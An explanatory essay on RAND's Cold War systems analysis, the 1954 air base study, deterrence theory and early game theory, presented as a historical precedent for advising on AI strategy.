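# Cold War Systems Analysis and Nuclear Strategy as Precedents for AI Strategy

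## What were systems analysis and nuclear strategy, and why compare AI strategy with them?

Systems analysis is a way of advising on large decisions by modelling the alternatives and comparing what each would cost and achieve. American analysts developed it after 1946 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and used it mainly to choose among weapons and forces that did not yet exist. Many of the same people wrote nuclear strategy, which concerns what nuclear weapons are for, how many a country needs, where to keep them, what to aim them at, and how to threaten their use without having to carry out the threat. In 1961 several of these civilians moved into the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, where they applied their methods first to the nuclear force and later to the war in Vietnam.

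People who now advise governments and companies on advanced artificial intelligence also work largely from models and forecasts of things that have not happened, and some look to the early Cold War for guidance.

### From operations research to systems analysis

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, which scientists did for the armed forces during the Second World War. Radar and other weapons were so new that officers had no experience with them. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a RAND guide for officials who used such studies, lists some of the questions this raised: when to start dropping the metal strips that confuse enemy radar, how to search for a submarine, and how to place destroyers around a convoy. The equipment already existed and the aim was clear. Combat supplied the data, and the results of the next convoy gave some indication of whether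 the advice was good.

As the war ended, the military wanted to keep its scientists. The Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force in 1947, paid the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of them under the name Project RAND. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history page from the professional society for operations research, dates the arrangement to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* gives 1946. The group's first task was to design an earth satellite within three weeks. In May 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation.

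Much of its early work compared weapons that the Air Force might spend years developing. An analyst choosing a future bomber had no combat data on it and could only guess what defences it would meet. Studies of this sort came to be called "systems analysis". Quade and Boucher use a household example to explain how they differ from narrower efficiency problems. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can compare the price, running costs and capacity of the models on sale, and be fairly confident in his answer. If he has decided only to spend more on his family's standard of living, he must choose among a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and the hard part is working out what the family wants.

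Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist who later ran systems analysis at the Pentagon, made a similar point about submarines in a passage that Quade and Boucher reprint. Analysts can find the best way to hunt submarines with certain ships in a given stretch of sea, because the only value judgement involved is that sinking them is desirable. Enthoven held that for national policy, analysts can only trace what each choice would lead to and cannot prove that any of them is best.

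Around 1950, RAND's analysts began to study national strategy. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon objected that strategy was an art and that techniques for comparing weapons would not carry over to it. Quade and Boucher say these sceptics were only partly right, citing the methods RAND had developed since and the growing influence of analysis on decision-makers. But influence is not evidence of accuracy, and they concede in the same chapter that military systems analysis lacks ways to test its validity. Their better argument is that nobody had relevant experience to rely on instead. No general had fought a nuclear war, and only calculation could show how many missiles a given set of targets might require.

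### The civilian strategists in the Pentagon

Four of the best-known civilian strategists worked at RAND at some point. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, led the study of overseas bomber bases that became the model of a successful systems analysis. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, had argued as early as 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars. Herman Kahn, a physicist, wrote about how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war, most famously in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Thomas Schelling, an economist, caught RAND's attention with his work on bargaining and first spent a summer there as a visiting consultant in 1957, according to Wilson (2019) in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*. The strategists belonged to a small circle, and in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked colleagues including Brodie,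 Schelling, Enthoven and Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, for criticism and advice.

Hitch and Enthoven soon gained the power to apply their ideas. McNamara became secretary of defense on 21 January 1961. According to the official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, he found officers planning by missions and weapons while civilians budgeted under headings such as personnel and construction. A secretary could hardly tell what a mission cost or what he might buy in its place. Hitch, now McNamara's comptroller, rebuilt the budget around objectives, with spending projected several years ahead. Enthoven, who had moved to the Defense Department in 1960, became Hitch's deputy for systems analysis, as the interviewer recounts in Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). Their staff compared weapons by cost and effectiveness and advised on which to buy and how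 many.

Many officers resented systems analysis. McNamara never won the willing support of most uniformed leaders, who lost some of their authority and some of their favourite programmes. Time's *The Whizziest Kid* reported the generals' fury, along with Enthoven's remark to an audience at the Naval War College that there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age" to cold analysis. This again defends analysis as necessary, but leaves open how far anyone should trust the results.

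### Deterrence, first and second strikes, and stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than he would gain. Suppose he would gain G from attacking, and expects with probability p to suffer damage D in return. The threat deters him if p × D is larger than G. These are the attacker's own estimates, which is why the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) account of deterrence requires both the capability to carry out the threat and the enemy's understanding of it.

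In the late 1950s many commentators thought that a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would still be folly if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites in very strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed.

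Wohlstetter's reply rests on the difference between a first strike, an attack on an opponent who has not yet used nuclear weapons, and a second strike, the retaliation. Only a second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and retaliate, deters, and he set out what it requires. In peacetime, the force must be affordable and safe to operate. In war, it must survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy targets that may themselves be sheltered. A bomber must succeed at all five wartime stages. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance at each, it completes its mission about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

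Counterforce means targeting the opponent's weapons instead of its cities. William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, briefed McNamara on the idea on 10 February 1961, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Counterforce might spare civilians and blunt the enemy's remaining attack, but weapons able to destroy an opponent's missiles in retaliation can also destroy them in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that a force good at blunting an enemy's attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless a very strong second-strike capability went with it.

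Vulnerable forces are dangerous to both sides. Suppose two countries each keep 100 bombers on ten open airfields, and two bombers getting through can destroy an airfield and everything on it. The country that strikes first uses 20 bombers, destroys all 100 of the other's, and has 80 left. Even if neither wants a war, each has a reason to strike first when it receives an ambiguous radar warning, and each knows that the other has the same reason. Buying another 100 bombers for the same ten airfields doesn't help, because 20 attackers can still destroy them all. If the weapons are instead on submarines that nobody can find, striking first destroys none of them and brings certain retaliation, so a leader who receives a doubtful warning can wait.

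Analysts call this second condition strategic stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Schelling introduced the idea in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*. There Schelling (1980) pictures a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to for the same reason.

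### Why people compare AI strategy with this history

AI strategy is advice on the large choices about advanced AI, such as how fast to develop it, who should control it and how rival states should treat one another's projects. AI macrostrategy, its widest form, is concerned with which of those choices most affect humanity's long-run prospects. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the closest historical analogue "may be with the beginning years of the Cold War", when new technologies forced governments to rethink the whole security order. That rethinking took decades, required new disciplines and depended on politicians and technical experts working together. Other writers go further and propose deterrence arrangements for AI modelled on the nuclear ones.

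The most obvious similarity is that both groups advise on events that nobody has seen. Pruet and colleagues open by supposing that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and the missile submarines that the United States is now building, which are valuable because they are hard to find, might no longer be a dependable second-strike force. The reasoning is much like Wohlstetter's. However, the tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues concede that few measurements of AI's effect on science exist and that nobody can reliably project that effect.

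The pace of events adds to the difficulty. Cold War planners had to commit money to weapons years before they knew what the weapons would face, and could no longer wait for a war to begin before preparing. Pruet and colleagues point out that ChatGPT did not exist four years before they wrote, and that roughly one person in ten now uses large AI models. None of the national security experts they interviewed felt confident predicting what comes next.

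Outsiders also have trouble checking the models. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had done operations research during the war, used public information to assess the nuclear balance in a 1956 book. He judged it fairly safe to assume that no secret invention would upset his conclusions, and thought it unlikely that anyone had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Two years later Wohlstetter could report that such warheads were coming. Blackett was competent, but secret information had invalidated his calculations. An analyst who judges AI from published results may be in the same position. Pruet and colleagues say that progress will depend on better information from the AI laboratories, as the theory of deterrence once depended on nuclear scientists. OpenAI is one of those laboratories, and has an interest in how governments see AI, much as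 the Air Force had an interest in what RAND concluded about bombers.

The likeness is only partial, because AI strategists still disagree about what the technology will be able to do. By the 1950s, nuclear analysts knew a good deal about what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and argued mainly about forces, plans and human behaviour.

### What a single precedent can show

No nuclear war took place, but people disagree about why. RAND credits its theories of deterrence with helping to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck. The absence of war fits both accounts. No war tested the strategists' plans, so events didn't prove the strategists wrong either.

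Schelling wrote during the Cold War that if the Russians provoked a crisis and no war followed, they would have little reason to think the risk had been small, any more than someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should decide that the game is safe. The same reasoning applies to the Cold War as a whole. The first Soviet atomic test was in 1949, and the Soviet Union ended 42 years later, in 1991. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been about 66 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been 43 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year, 12 per cent. The fact that no nuclear war happened is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the danger, but it does little to show which of the lower estimates is right.

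Even if we had a reliable figure for the risk, we would not know how the strategists had affected it. Wilson argues that Wohlstetter and others attached the idea of stability to basing and targeting proposals they had worked out years earlier. If he is right, some policies that seem to have come from the theory preceded it, and the theory deserves less credit or blame.

Nuclear strategy is a single case, so we cannot use it to estimate how often AI strategists will make the same mistakes. People also chose this precedent because it resembles the present, and we might draw other lessons from a different one, such as the early regulation of aviation or medicines.

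A single case can still prove that something is possible. If able analysts with good access to information went badly wrong, then ability and access do not guarantee sound conclusions, and the documents may show how the errors arose. Some of their estimates could later be checked against the facts, though the largest never were. Wohlstetter's colleagues, for example, reviewed early claims about the cost, performance and delivery dates of missiles and aircraft. The cost of one missile had gone from an estimated $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. The errors were large, nearly all optimistic, and worst for the weapons the forecasters had known least about.

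## How did a RAND systems analysis reach its answer?

RAND's analysts knew how poor such forecasts could be, but they did not need exact figures to choose between two weapons. If one looked twice as good as the other, it could still be the better choice even if some of the estimates were badly wrong. They aimed to find differences of that size.

### Objectives, models and criteria

*An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955), condensed from lectures Hitch prepared for Air Force audiences, briefly describes the method. The analyst begins with an objective, such as destroying certain targets, and sets out alternative ways to achieve it. A cost model adds up what each alternative would cost to buy and run over several years. An effectiveness model estimates what each would achieve, such as how many bombers would survive an attack on their bases, get past enemy fighters and hit their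 targets. The analyst then ranks the alternatives using a criterion, which is a rule for comparing their costs and results, and recommends the one that ranks highest.

Hitch thought the criterion was often the central problem. A business can subtract its costs from its revenues because both are in dollars. A military planner may want to destroy targets or make war less likely, and may use up crews, aircraft and money to do it. These gains and losses have no common unit. Wartime operations research had mostly avoided this problem. When analysts looked for the best bomber formation over Germany, the aircraft, bombs and targets were already fixed. They could seek the formation that destroyed the most for a given loss, or the one that lost the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction, and both rules gave the same answer.

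When analysts can also choose the aircraft, the result can depend on their criterion. Suppose an air force must get 90 bombs to their targets, one to a bomber. A slow bomber costs $1 million and gets through 60 per cent of the time, while a fast one costs $3 million and gets through 90 per cent of the time. The air force could send 150 slow bombers for $150 million and lose 60 crews, or send 100 fast ones for $300 million and lose 10. An analyst who minimises dollars will recommend the slow bomber, and one who minimises deaths will recommend the fast one. The fast bombers save 50 crews for an extra $150 million, so the choice depends on whether saving a crew is worth $3 million, which analysts can't determine from either model.

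In an early RAND study, the mathematician Edwin Paxson compared a vast number of possible bombers for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. He ranked them by damage per dollar and did not count the lives of the crews. Large numbers of cheap, slow aircraft did well on that measure because losing them cost little. The Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the study. Comparing more designs would not have helped Paxson, because he would have ranked them all by the same criterion.

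Analysts could not compare every possible case. Hitch calculated that a bomber problem with ten variable features, each with only two possible values, has more than 1,000 cases (2¹⁰ = 1,024). With four values each, it has more than a million. Faster computers helped, but someone still had to collect the data for every case, so the analyst had to decide beforehand what to leave out. Hitch believed that most of the analyses that went wrong did so at this point, either by including too much useless detail or by leaving out something that the decision depended on.

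Analysts could simplify a problem by optimising one part of a force instead of the whole, using a criterion suited to that part. Hitch called this suboptimization, and he thought it worked when the choice had little effect elsewhere. For instance, if the Air Force had already decided to keep some bombers in the United States, an analyst could compare bigger aircraft with tankers as ways to extend their range, and choose whichever would destroy the most targets for the money.

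It is easy to draw the boundary of a system too tightly. Some American interceptors carried enough armament for a 50 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber they had intercepted, which experienced officers considered very good by Second World War standards. RAND's analysts found that buying an interceptor, running it and getting it into position to fire cost so much that even lavish spending on armament would hardly change the total. Heavier armament would reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent but raise the number of bombers the defence could kill by nearly half. The officers had been economising on the cheapest part of the system. Hitch admitted that seeing this did not require an elaborate analysis, and he was sure that some officers had worked it out for themselves, but the doctrine did not change until RAND presented one.

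### The air base study

Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases began in 1951 with questions from the Air Staff. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) treated the bomber force as fixed. By 1956 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, was to have about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. In peacetime most B-47s would be kept at some 30 bases in the United States. Under the plan in force when the study began, nearly all would move overseas when war broke out and fight from there.

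Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four ways of using bases in wartime. The bombers could operate from advanced bases near the Soviet Union or from intermediate overseas bases farther away. They could also stay in the United States between missions and either refuel in the air from tankers or land overseas just long enough to refuel on the ground.

To compare these, the analysts traced how costs and losses changed with four distances: from the base to its targets, to good places for entering Soviet air defences, to its source of supply, and to the places from which the Soviets could attack it.

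The distance to the targets favoured bases close to the Soviet Union. Soviet industrial targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the United States. Using tankers to get B-47s to a target 3,600 miles away cost three times as much as operating them at their unrefuelled radius, and at 5,200 miles it cost ten times as much, because each increase in distance required more tankers. Landing to refuel was far cheaper. A refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the base and repairing damage.

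Overseas bases also gave bombers better entry points into the Soviet Union. The shortest routes from America crossed the Arctic, so bombers would have to fly in daylight in summer, and the Soviets could concentrate their defences in the north. Bombers that refuelled around the edges of the Soviet Union could come in from the south at night, and the Soviets would have to spread out their fighters.

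Running a wing from an overseas base cost over 50 per cent more than running it at home, but once the wing was overseas, it made little difference to the cost whether supplies travelled a short way or 10,000 miles.

Closeness to the enemy became an argument against forward bases, because a base close enough to attack the Soviet Union easily was also easy for the Soviets to attack. About five-sixths of the planned overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where bombers could arrive with little warning, and most had no time to evacuate their aircraft. If half the Soviet bombs fell within 4,000 feet of their target, a single 40-kiloton bomb would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft in the open on most bases. Moving back to intermediate bases barely helped, because they were still outside the American radar network and the bombers needed more tankers.

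The analysts looked for the way of basing bombers that would destroy most of a set of Soviet industrial targets in the first two months of a war at the lowest cost. The set had 100 aiming points, chosen to cover much of the Soviet steel, petroleum, nitrogen compound, aircraft engine and motor vehicle industries. For each way of basing the bombers, the analysts worked out how many had to fly to do this damage, and added enough to replace those the Soviets would shoot down or destroy on the ground. They then added the cost of tankers, bases and defences, and subtracted the value of what the Air Force would already have.

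In the modelled war, the Soviets always struck first and used their bombs as effectively as possible against whichever system they faced. They used 30 atomic bombs against SAC in the mildest case and 240 in the worst, where they also used countermeasures that weakened American defences. The two sides then took turns to strike, except that in the worst case the Soviets struck twice for every strike from the overseas bases. The table gives the resulting three-year costs in billions of dollars.

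| Soviet bombs used against SAC | US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | US bases, refuelling in the air | Advanced overseas bases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 18.3 | 36.0 | 28.4 |
| 120 | 22.3 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| 240 | 30.2 | 59.6 | 59.8 |

Most of the rise in the last column is the cost of replacing bombers lost on the ground. With the force on advanced overseas bases, the Air Force would have had to buy 580 extra B-47s in the mildest case, 1,500 in the middle case and 3,020 in the worst. If it kept the bombers at home and refuelled them on the ground overseas, the numbers would have been 40, 395 and 913.

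Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended basing the bombers in the United States and refuelling them on the ground overseas. The refuelling bases would be no safer from bombs than the others, but they would usually be empty. Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets would need at least 4.5 hours to detect bombers landing in Britain, order and prepare an attack, and fly there, and at least 10.5 hours for French Morocco. A bomber that stayed two or three hours would have left by then. The Air Force would also keep more bases than it needed, use them irregularly and fly decoy missions, so that the Soviets could not tell which were occupied. In the United States, the bombers would escape an attack by taking off on warning.

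The Air Force was already moving in this direction when the report appeared in April 1954. It planned to run some of its medium bombers from the United States through refuelling bases. The analysts called their preferred system more feasible than the one it was replacing.

### How much rested on guesses about the Soviet Union

Some of the inputs could be checked. Anyone with a map could measure the distances, and the Air Force could fly a B-47 with a tanker or build a runway and see what it cost. But nobody could check how many bombs the Soviets would have in 1956, how many they would use against SAC, how well their bombers and fighters would perform, or whether their leaders would attempt a surprise attack. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about the share of American bombers that Soviet defences would shoot down.

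Wohlstetter and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing systems that used the same aircraft. If Soviet fighters turned out better than expected, every system lost more bombers, and the ranking changed little. They also ran what is now called a sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see which ones the conclusion depended on. Ground refuelling was cheapest whether the Soviets used 30 bombs or 240, at about half the cost of refuelling in the air. Second place depended on the number of Soviet bombs. Advanced overseas bases were clearly cheaper than air refuelling against 30 bombs but no longer had that advantage against 120.

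The published figures also allow a rough comparison that assumes no bombers are lost on the ground. Each B-47 costs about $9.8 million over three years. Removing the cost of replacing bombers lost on the ground in the mildest case lowers the total for advanced overseas bases from $28.4 billion to about $22.7 billion, and for ground refuelling from $18.3 billion to about $17.9 billion. Ground refuelling, the recommended system, is still cheaper, though these totals include spending on base defence. Wohlstetter and colleagues likewise found that refuelling facilities cost much less than full operating bases even without counting vulnerability. A good part of the case for refuelling bases therefore rested on costs that the Air Force could check for itself.

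In another test, the analysts let the Air Force prepare for one level of Soviet attack and then face a stronger one. This was harsher than varying the number of bombs, because in the main comparisons the Air Force always knew its losses in advance and bought exactly the reserves it needed. They also reversed the criterion, fixing the budget and comparing how many targets each system could destroy. The ranking stayed the same, but the gaps grew much wider, because once a raid was large enough to swamp the defences, damage rose more than in proportion to the number of bombers. Depending on the criterion, the same set of models could be used to say that ground refuelling was about twice as good, or much better than that.

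The recommendation was less secure against an attack that came with little warning. For every system, the analysts assumed that the American bases were well inside the radar network and that the bombers could get away in time. Yet they had found that 18 of the 30 bases were near the coasts or the Canadian border and would have less than two hours' warning, in some cases less than one. They calculated that an attack with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States if there was too little warning, and less than 20 per cent if there was enough. The figures for the recommended system therefore depended on improvements in radar and evacuation that the Air Force had yet to make.

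RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) described large gaps in the warning system and a bomber force too slow to evacuate. Soviet missiles, which RAND expected by 1960 or 1961, would leave only minutes to get the bombers away. Wohlstetter and colleagues had foreseen in 1954 that such missiles would make evacuation insufficient, but had left the problem out of their study. The 1956 report proposed some fifty measures, including wider radar coverage, spare airfields and shelters for aircraft, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Refuelling overseas could remain a good idea, but it was no longer enough to keep the force safe.

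The 1956 report also makes a good criticism of the government's own war games. In these games, the Soviet attack usually devastated the United States but SAC still retaliated, which reassured the officials who ran them. RAND pointed out that the players had generally not been free to look for ways around the radar. The designers had assumed that SAC would get its warning. The same objection applies to the 1954 comparisons, although they stated the assumption explicitly and listed what the Air Force had to do to make it true.

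None of these calculations estimated the probability of a Soviet attack. RAND argued that people had been wrong before to count on an enemy's caution. On 26 November 1941, an American Army staff conference thought a Japanese attack unlikely because the hazards for Japan would be too great. The Japanese had been debating whether their chances at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60, and they went ahead even though most leaned towards the lower figure. The example shows that a government may accept a gamble its opponent considers reckless, but not how likely the Soviet government was to do so, and American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in these years proved much too high. The stronger argument was that if 5 per cent of the budget would protect most of the force, it might be worth spending even if an attack was improbable. That argument cannot support an unlimited number of precautions,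 because precautions that look cheap individually may be expensive together.

### What the bases were for

Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that their criterion covered only part of the bombers' purpose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted SAC to destroy Soviet bomber bases and to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. Advanced overseas bases had an advantage in the second task, where targets would change quickly. Deterrence was another purpose, and they observed that the best force for preventing a war need not be the best for winning it. Their main calculations nevertheless measured the cost of destroying Soviet industry. The 1956 report made surviving a surprise attack the central test and called the protection of SAC the most important element of stability. This fits Wilson's view that the proposals for bases came before the idea of stability.

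A year after the 1954 report, Hitch used the choice between American and overseas bases as his example of a problem that "won't factor". Overseas bases had political and strategic value far beyond SAC, so an analyst could not settle the choice by asking what was best for SAC, unless everyone understood that the answer covered only some of the important factors. Wohlstetter and colleagues had been more confident, writing that the choice of locations was wide enough to insure against political mishaps and that the Air Force could decide between overseas and domestic systems on cost and effectiveness.

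By 1960 Wohlstetter was complaining that readers had taken him for an opponent of overseas bases. He replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine that he considered them "indispensable" and had examined only their use in supporting the deterrent. In a limited war with conventional bombs, he argued, aircraft would have to fly many missions over a long period, which would cost far more from across an ocean. Building and running bases was also a form of economic aid that Congress would readily pay for. He had made these reservations in his original article.

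### RAND's warnings about its own method

Some of the most direct criticism of systems analysis came from inside RAND. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, written the same year as the air base study, Alchian and Kessel (1954) raised the possibility that such studies would do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed. Their objection concerns what decision-makers do with an analysis, so a better model could not answer it.

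Hitch worried about analysts who put a single best guess into each slot of a model. If a result depends on ten such guesses, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is less than 1 per cent (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The analyst has then planned for one future and ignored nearly all the others. Hitch preferred to look for a system that would do well in most circumstances, even if it was not the best in any of them. When he could find none, he would at least work out what it cost to insure against disaster. He thought an analysis might be most valuable for prompting people to invent such systems. The air base study supports him, since it worked out in detail how refuelling bases could survive an attack by being empty when it came, rather than only ranking existing plans.

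Hitch did not think intuition was a safe alternative. On election night in 1952, a UNIVAC computer correctly predicted the result from a few early returns, but the experts were so sure it was wrong that they suppressed its answer. In 1954 the computer was badly wrong and the experts did reasonably well. Hitch concluded that people should use both. Nuclear planners, however, could not find out within hours who was right, as everyone does on an election night.

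Hitch mainly argued that the difficulties came from the problems, not from systems analysis. A decision about future bombers involved technology, military operations, economics and politics. Nobody was expert in all of them, so nobody's unaided judgement deserved trust either. A systems analysis could at least combine what the different experts knew. Like Enthoven's defence of cold analysis, this argument leaves open how far to trust the answer. Hitch granted that the case for analysing such broad problems was "comparatively unproved" by results.

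Lists of common mistakes followed, including Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann's *Ten Common Pitfalls*. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) warned that the question was important, not the model, and advised analysts to go back over a problem repeatedly and to create alternatives as well as eliminate them. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966), the mathematician Edward Quade, who later edited the guide for officials with Boucher, separated the dangers that come with the problem from those that come from the analyst. The first group included choosing a measure of effectiveness, treating uncertainty and handling what he called "nonquantifiables". The second included bias and too little attention to formulating the problem. Crews' lives in Paxson's study and the political value of overseas bases in Wohlstetter's are hard to quantify, and an analyst who leaves such things out of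 the total in effect values them at zero. Quade still believed that systems analysis offered a decision-maker more than the older methods did.

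## What did game theory contribute to nuclear strategy?

In the air base study, Wohlstetter and colleagues assumed that the Soviets would attack whichever system the Americans built in the most damaging way they could. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The mathematician John von Neumann published his first paper on it in 1928, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first extensive account in 1944. In *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND primer for readers who know only arithmetic, Williams (1954) recalled that economists were very reserved about the theory, while military scientists quickly saw uses for it.

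### A bomber and a fighter

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In Williams's military example, two bombers fly together, one carrying the bomb and the other carrying equipment such as radar jammers. One position in the formation gets more protection from the other bomber's guns. An enemy fighter can make one pass at one of the bombers. The table gives the bomb carrier's percentage chance of surviving.

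| | Fighter attacks exposed position | Fighter attacks protected position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bomb in exposed position | 60 | 100 |
| Bomb in protected position | 100 | 80 |

If the commander always puts the bomb in the protected position, which is the natural choice, the enemy will soon learn this and always attack there, and the carrier will survive 80 per cent of the time. He can do better by sometimes using the exposed position. Suppose he uses the protected position with probability q. If the fighter attacks the exposed position, the carrier's chance of surviving, in per cent, is 60(1 − q) + 100q, or 60 + 40q. If it attacks the protected position, the chance is 100(1 − q) + 80q, or 100 − 20q. The two are equal when q is 2/3, and both are then 86⅔ per cent. With any other q, the fighter can choose a target that lowers the carrier's chance below 86⅔ per cent.

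A similar calculation shows that the fighter should attack the protected position two times in three, which holds the carrier to 86⅔ per cent wherever the bomb is. Each side uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed odds. The commander could even tell the enemy his odds, as long as he used something like a die to make each choice and kept the result secret.

Von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value, which is both the most that one player can guarantee himself on average and the least that the other can hold him to.

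### Why RAND expected much from it

The theorem appealed to people planning against the Soviet Union because they did not need to know what the enemy intended, only what his options were and what each outcome was worth. In the RAND textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Games*, McKinsey (1952) listed military strategy among the subjects to which the mathematics applied, along with chess, poker and economics. Williams compared game theory with Newton's theory of gravitation, which also succeeds by leaving almost everything out, but added that game theory was still an infant "capable only of scattered contributions".

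Several of those contributions were tactical. In one of Williams's problems, a defender has two installations, one worth three times as much as the other, and can protect only one. The attacker can strike only one. The defender should protect the more valuable installation three times in four. Less obviously, the attacker should strike the less valuable one three times in four, because it is usually undefended.

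Game theorists also solved duels. Suppose a fighter and a bomber are closing on each other with one shot each, and each can see whether the other has fired. If one fires and misses, the other can wait until it cannot miss. If the fighter's chance of hitting at some range is p and the bomber's is q, the fighter wins with probability p by firing first and 1 − q by letting the bomber fire first. The same reasoning applies to the bomber, so both should hold their fire while p + q is less than 1 and shoot when it reaches 1.

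Work on games also overlapped with linear programming, a method of allocating limited resources that George Dantzig developed for military logistics. Linear programming has the same mathematical structure as two-person zero-sum games. Industrial firms soon used linear programming heavily.

### Why it stalled on strategy

An air force can estimate survival rates from trials and combat, and moderate errors in them may do little harm. For example, if the bomb carrier's chance of surviving in the exposed position were 40 per cent instead of 60, the best odds would change from two in three to three in four, but the value of the game would fall only from 86⅔ to 85 per cent. A nuclear strategist, by contrast, had to put numbers on losing a city or giving up Berlin, and then guess what numbers the Soviet leaders would put on them.

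Another difficulty was that average payoffs hide the risk of ruin. Williams compared an even chance of winning or losing 1 unit with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000. Both average zero, but a player who would be ruined by losing 1,000 will avoid the second bet. If the analyst replaces the units with what each outcome is worth to each player, one side's gain will probably no longer equal the other's loss. The game is then not zero-sum, and the minimax theorem does not apply.

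The two nuclear powers were in this position because both would lose from a war. For such games, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2018) presents the two best-known games of this kind with nuclear states as the players. In the table, each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and state A's ranking is listed first.

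| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A attacks, B waits | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A waits, B attacks | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both attack | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to attack, although both would prefer that neither did.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In this game, war is the worst outcome for both sides, and "attack" can stand for any refusal to give way. If neither player randomizes, there are two equilibria, one where A wins and one where B wins. A government can't use the game to decide whether to stand firm, because both equilibria are equally good solutions.

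Chicken also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but it makes little sense as advice. Suppose state A values winning at 1, peace at 0, backing down at −1 and war at −c. In this equilibrium B backs down with probability (c − 1)/c, which makes A indifferent between waiting and attacking. If c is 10, B backs down 90 per cent of the time, and if c is 100, 99 per cent of the time. B therefore backs down more often when A has more to lose from a war, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

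### The Flood and Dresher experiment

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, invented the game later named the prisoner's dilemma to test whether people actually play the equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) describes the experiment. Two people played 100 times and communicated only through their choices. The payoffs were in cents, with the first player's (Row's) given first.

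| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both had defected throughout, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65, which is possible only if both cooperated in exactly 60 of the 100 plays and Column cooperated in ten more plays than Row overall. Row therefore cooperated in 60 to 75 plays and Column in 70 to 85.

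One player was the economist Armen Alchian, who later warned about the misuse of systems analysis, and the other was a mathematician. In a story that Econlib (2013) reprinted, the mathematician was the first to try cooperating, and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. Cooperation broke down just before the end.

Flood and Dresher thought the result counted against Nash's equilibrium and in favour of a principle of splitting the difference. Nash objected that the players had played one long game, not 100 separate ones, so each could respond to what the other had done. A player might cooperate until his opponent defected and then defect for ever. If both planned to do this, neither would gain much by defecting early.

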